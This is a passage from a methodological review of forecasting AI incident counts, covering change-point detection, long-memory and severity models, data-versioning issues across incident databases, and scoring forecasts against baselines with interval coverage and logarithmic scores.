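A second method does not confirm the breaks that PELT found in the self-driving data. Abraham and colleagues also sorted the months into groups by risk and trend, and compared these groups with PELT's periods. The agreement score was only 0.025, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is a perfect match. The two methods may still be complementary, as Abraham and colleagues believe, since PELT finds periods and the other method finds similar months.

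After these corrections, the forecaster can test the remaining variation for long memory. If the series is too short for that test, the forecaster should calculate the range for several values of *H*. With a monthly variance of 30, the standard deviation of next year's count rises from 19 at an *H* of 0.5 to 51 at 0.9. This difference is modest compared with the gap between forecasts with and without growth, so a forecaster with little time should spend it on drift.

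Severity needs its own model because otherwise one disaster could look like a change in the trend of the whole series. The severity model depends on the first step, since splitting an event into ten entries lowers the severity per entry, but it can be fitted before the memory test. To forecast total harm, the forecaster simulates the number of incidents from the count model and draws a severity for each from the severity model. If incidents become more severe as they become more frequent, the simulation must include that link.

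### Scoring the forecasts

To score a forecast, the forecaster has to say in advance which number will decide the outcome. For example, Good Judgment Open's *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026), a question on a public forecasting site, asks how many AI incidents and hazards involving healthcare, drugs and biotechnology the OECD will record for February to May 2026. It specifies which filter to use on the OECD's chart and that the result will be determined once the May data are available. But it does not specify how long to wait for late entries, and the total mixes harmful events with warnings.

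Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that totals for past years keep changing, so the forecaster also has to name the version of the data. The dataset behind the forecast of a six- to elevenfold rise has 215 incidents for 2024, while Stanford HAI has 233. Growth to 362 in 2025 is therefore 68% from the first figure or 55% from the second.

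Abraham and colleagues predicted 0.8 self-driving incidents a month from March 2025 to February 2026, or about ten in total. Atherton's list for May to July 2026 alone added at least four incidents from that period: two involving Zoox robotaxis, one involving Waymo and one in Zhuzhou, China. Someone who scored the forecast in April 2026 would have missed them. The best approach is to score each forecast twice, using copies of the database saved, for example, one month and one year after the forecast period ends.

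Forecasters should also state the predicted count. The forecast of a six- to elevenfold rise was for 1,250 to 2,500 incidents in 2030. Its base was 215, which the text describes as the 2025 figure but the table lists as the total for 2024. Measured from the 362 incidents reported for 2025, the same forecast is a rise of only 3.5 to 6.9 times. Its median for 2026 is 438, below the 520 to 585 that the multiples imply with 362 as the base.

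#### Comparing forecasts with a simple baseline

A useful score compares the forecast with a baseline that is hard to beat. For 2024, the same team's model predicted 204 incidents, and their baseline, a three-year average scaled up by recent growth, predicted 160. The actual total was 215, so the model was 11 too low. Repeating the 52% growth of 2023 would have predicted 227, which is 12 too high.

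The team's 90% intervals contained the totals for all three test years, 2022 to 2024. The team had tuned the intervals on those years, but three successes would be weak evidence even without the tuning. They would happen 73% of the time if the true coverage were 90%, and 34% of the time if it were only 70%. The one-year intervals were on average 1.7 times as wide as the count, but the interval for 2030 is only 0.66 times as wide as its median forecast. A five-year forecast should normally be less certain than a one-year forecast, so the interval for 2030 is probably too narrow.

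#### Rewarding honest uncertainty

Scoring forecasts by how often their intervals contain the actual count rewards very wide intervals. The logarithmic score avoids this. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast assigned to the actual count, and a score closer to zero is better. The scores below use a normal approximation to each forecast.

| Illustrative forecast | Score if the count is 350 | Score if it is 460 | Score if it is 560 |
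|---|---|---|---|
| No growth: 362, standard deviation 19 | −4.1 | −17.1 | −58.0 |
| Growth: 561, standard deviation 24 | −43.8 | −13.2 | −4.1 |
| Equal chance of each | −4.8 | −13.9 | −4.8 |
| Wide: 362, standard deviation 100 | −5.5 | −6.0 | −7.5 |

A forecaster who gives equal weight to growth and no growth scores only 0.7 points worse than one who chose correctly, and avoids the very large loss from choosing wrongly. But the equal-weight forecast does badly if growth slows to 27% and the count reaches 460. The wide forecast does not score best in either main scenario, but it is the safest when the forecaster may have missed a scenario.

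One year gives only one annual score. Monthly forecasts, or separate forecasts for different kinds of harm, give more scores, but those scores are not independent. If editors search more thoroughly, many of the forecasts will be too low at once.

Forecasts of harm should not be scored by average squared error, because one disaster can dominate it. Comparing forecasts by how well they predict disasters takes too long. With 362 incidents a year, the largest exceeds 370 units in 5% of years if α is 1.5 and in 26% if α is 1.2, so ten years of data might not show which forecast is better. Moderately severe incidents give an answer sooner. About 11 incidents a year would exceed 10 units if α is 1.5 and about 23 if α is 1.2, a difference that one or two years of good severity data could reveal.

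### Forecasting in the 2026 literature

Research on incident governance has so far focused more on explaining past incidents than on predicting new ones. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* asks how forecasters could find early signs of new kinds of failure, and which methods from fields such as epidemiology and aviation would suit AI. The first question is harder to answer with a count-based model, because a kind of failure that has never occurred adds nothing to the count.

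Abraham and colleagues propose forecasting the stage a type of harm will reach instead of an exact number of incidents. In their hypothetical example, a type that is now rare has a 65% chance of staying rare and a 30% chance of entering a stage of rapid expansion. Such probabilities would be easy to score, but the team did not base them on enough past cases to test them. They also recommend testing self-exciting models on real and simulated incidents, letting reporting lags change over time, and including the uncertainty in exposure.

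Mengesha and colleagues compare two past periods but do not forecast a third. They warn that comparing annual totals can make a spike and its reversal look like a steady change. Still, 95% of the 44 AI risk and safety professionals who answered their survey said they would use other people's results from such analysis if the methods were sound.

That demand can give weak evidence too much influence. Abraham and colleagues cite an AI Incident Database blog post that described deepfake fraud as "a default business model". Four days later, *The Guardian* reported the claim under a headline calling the post a study.
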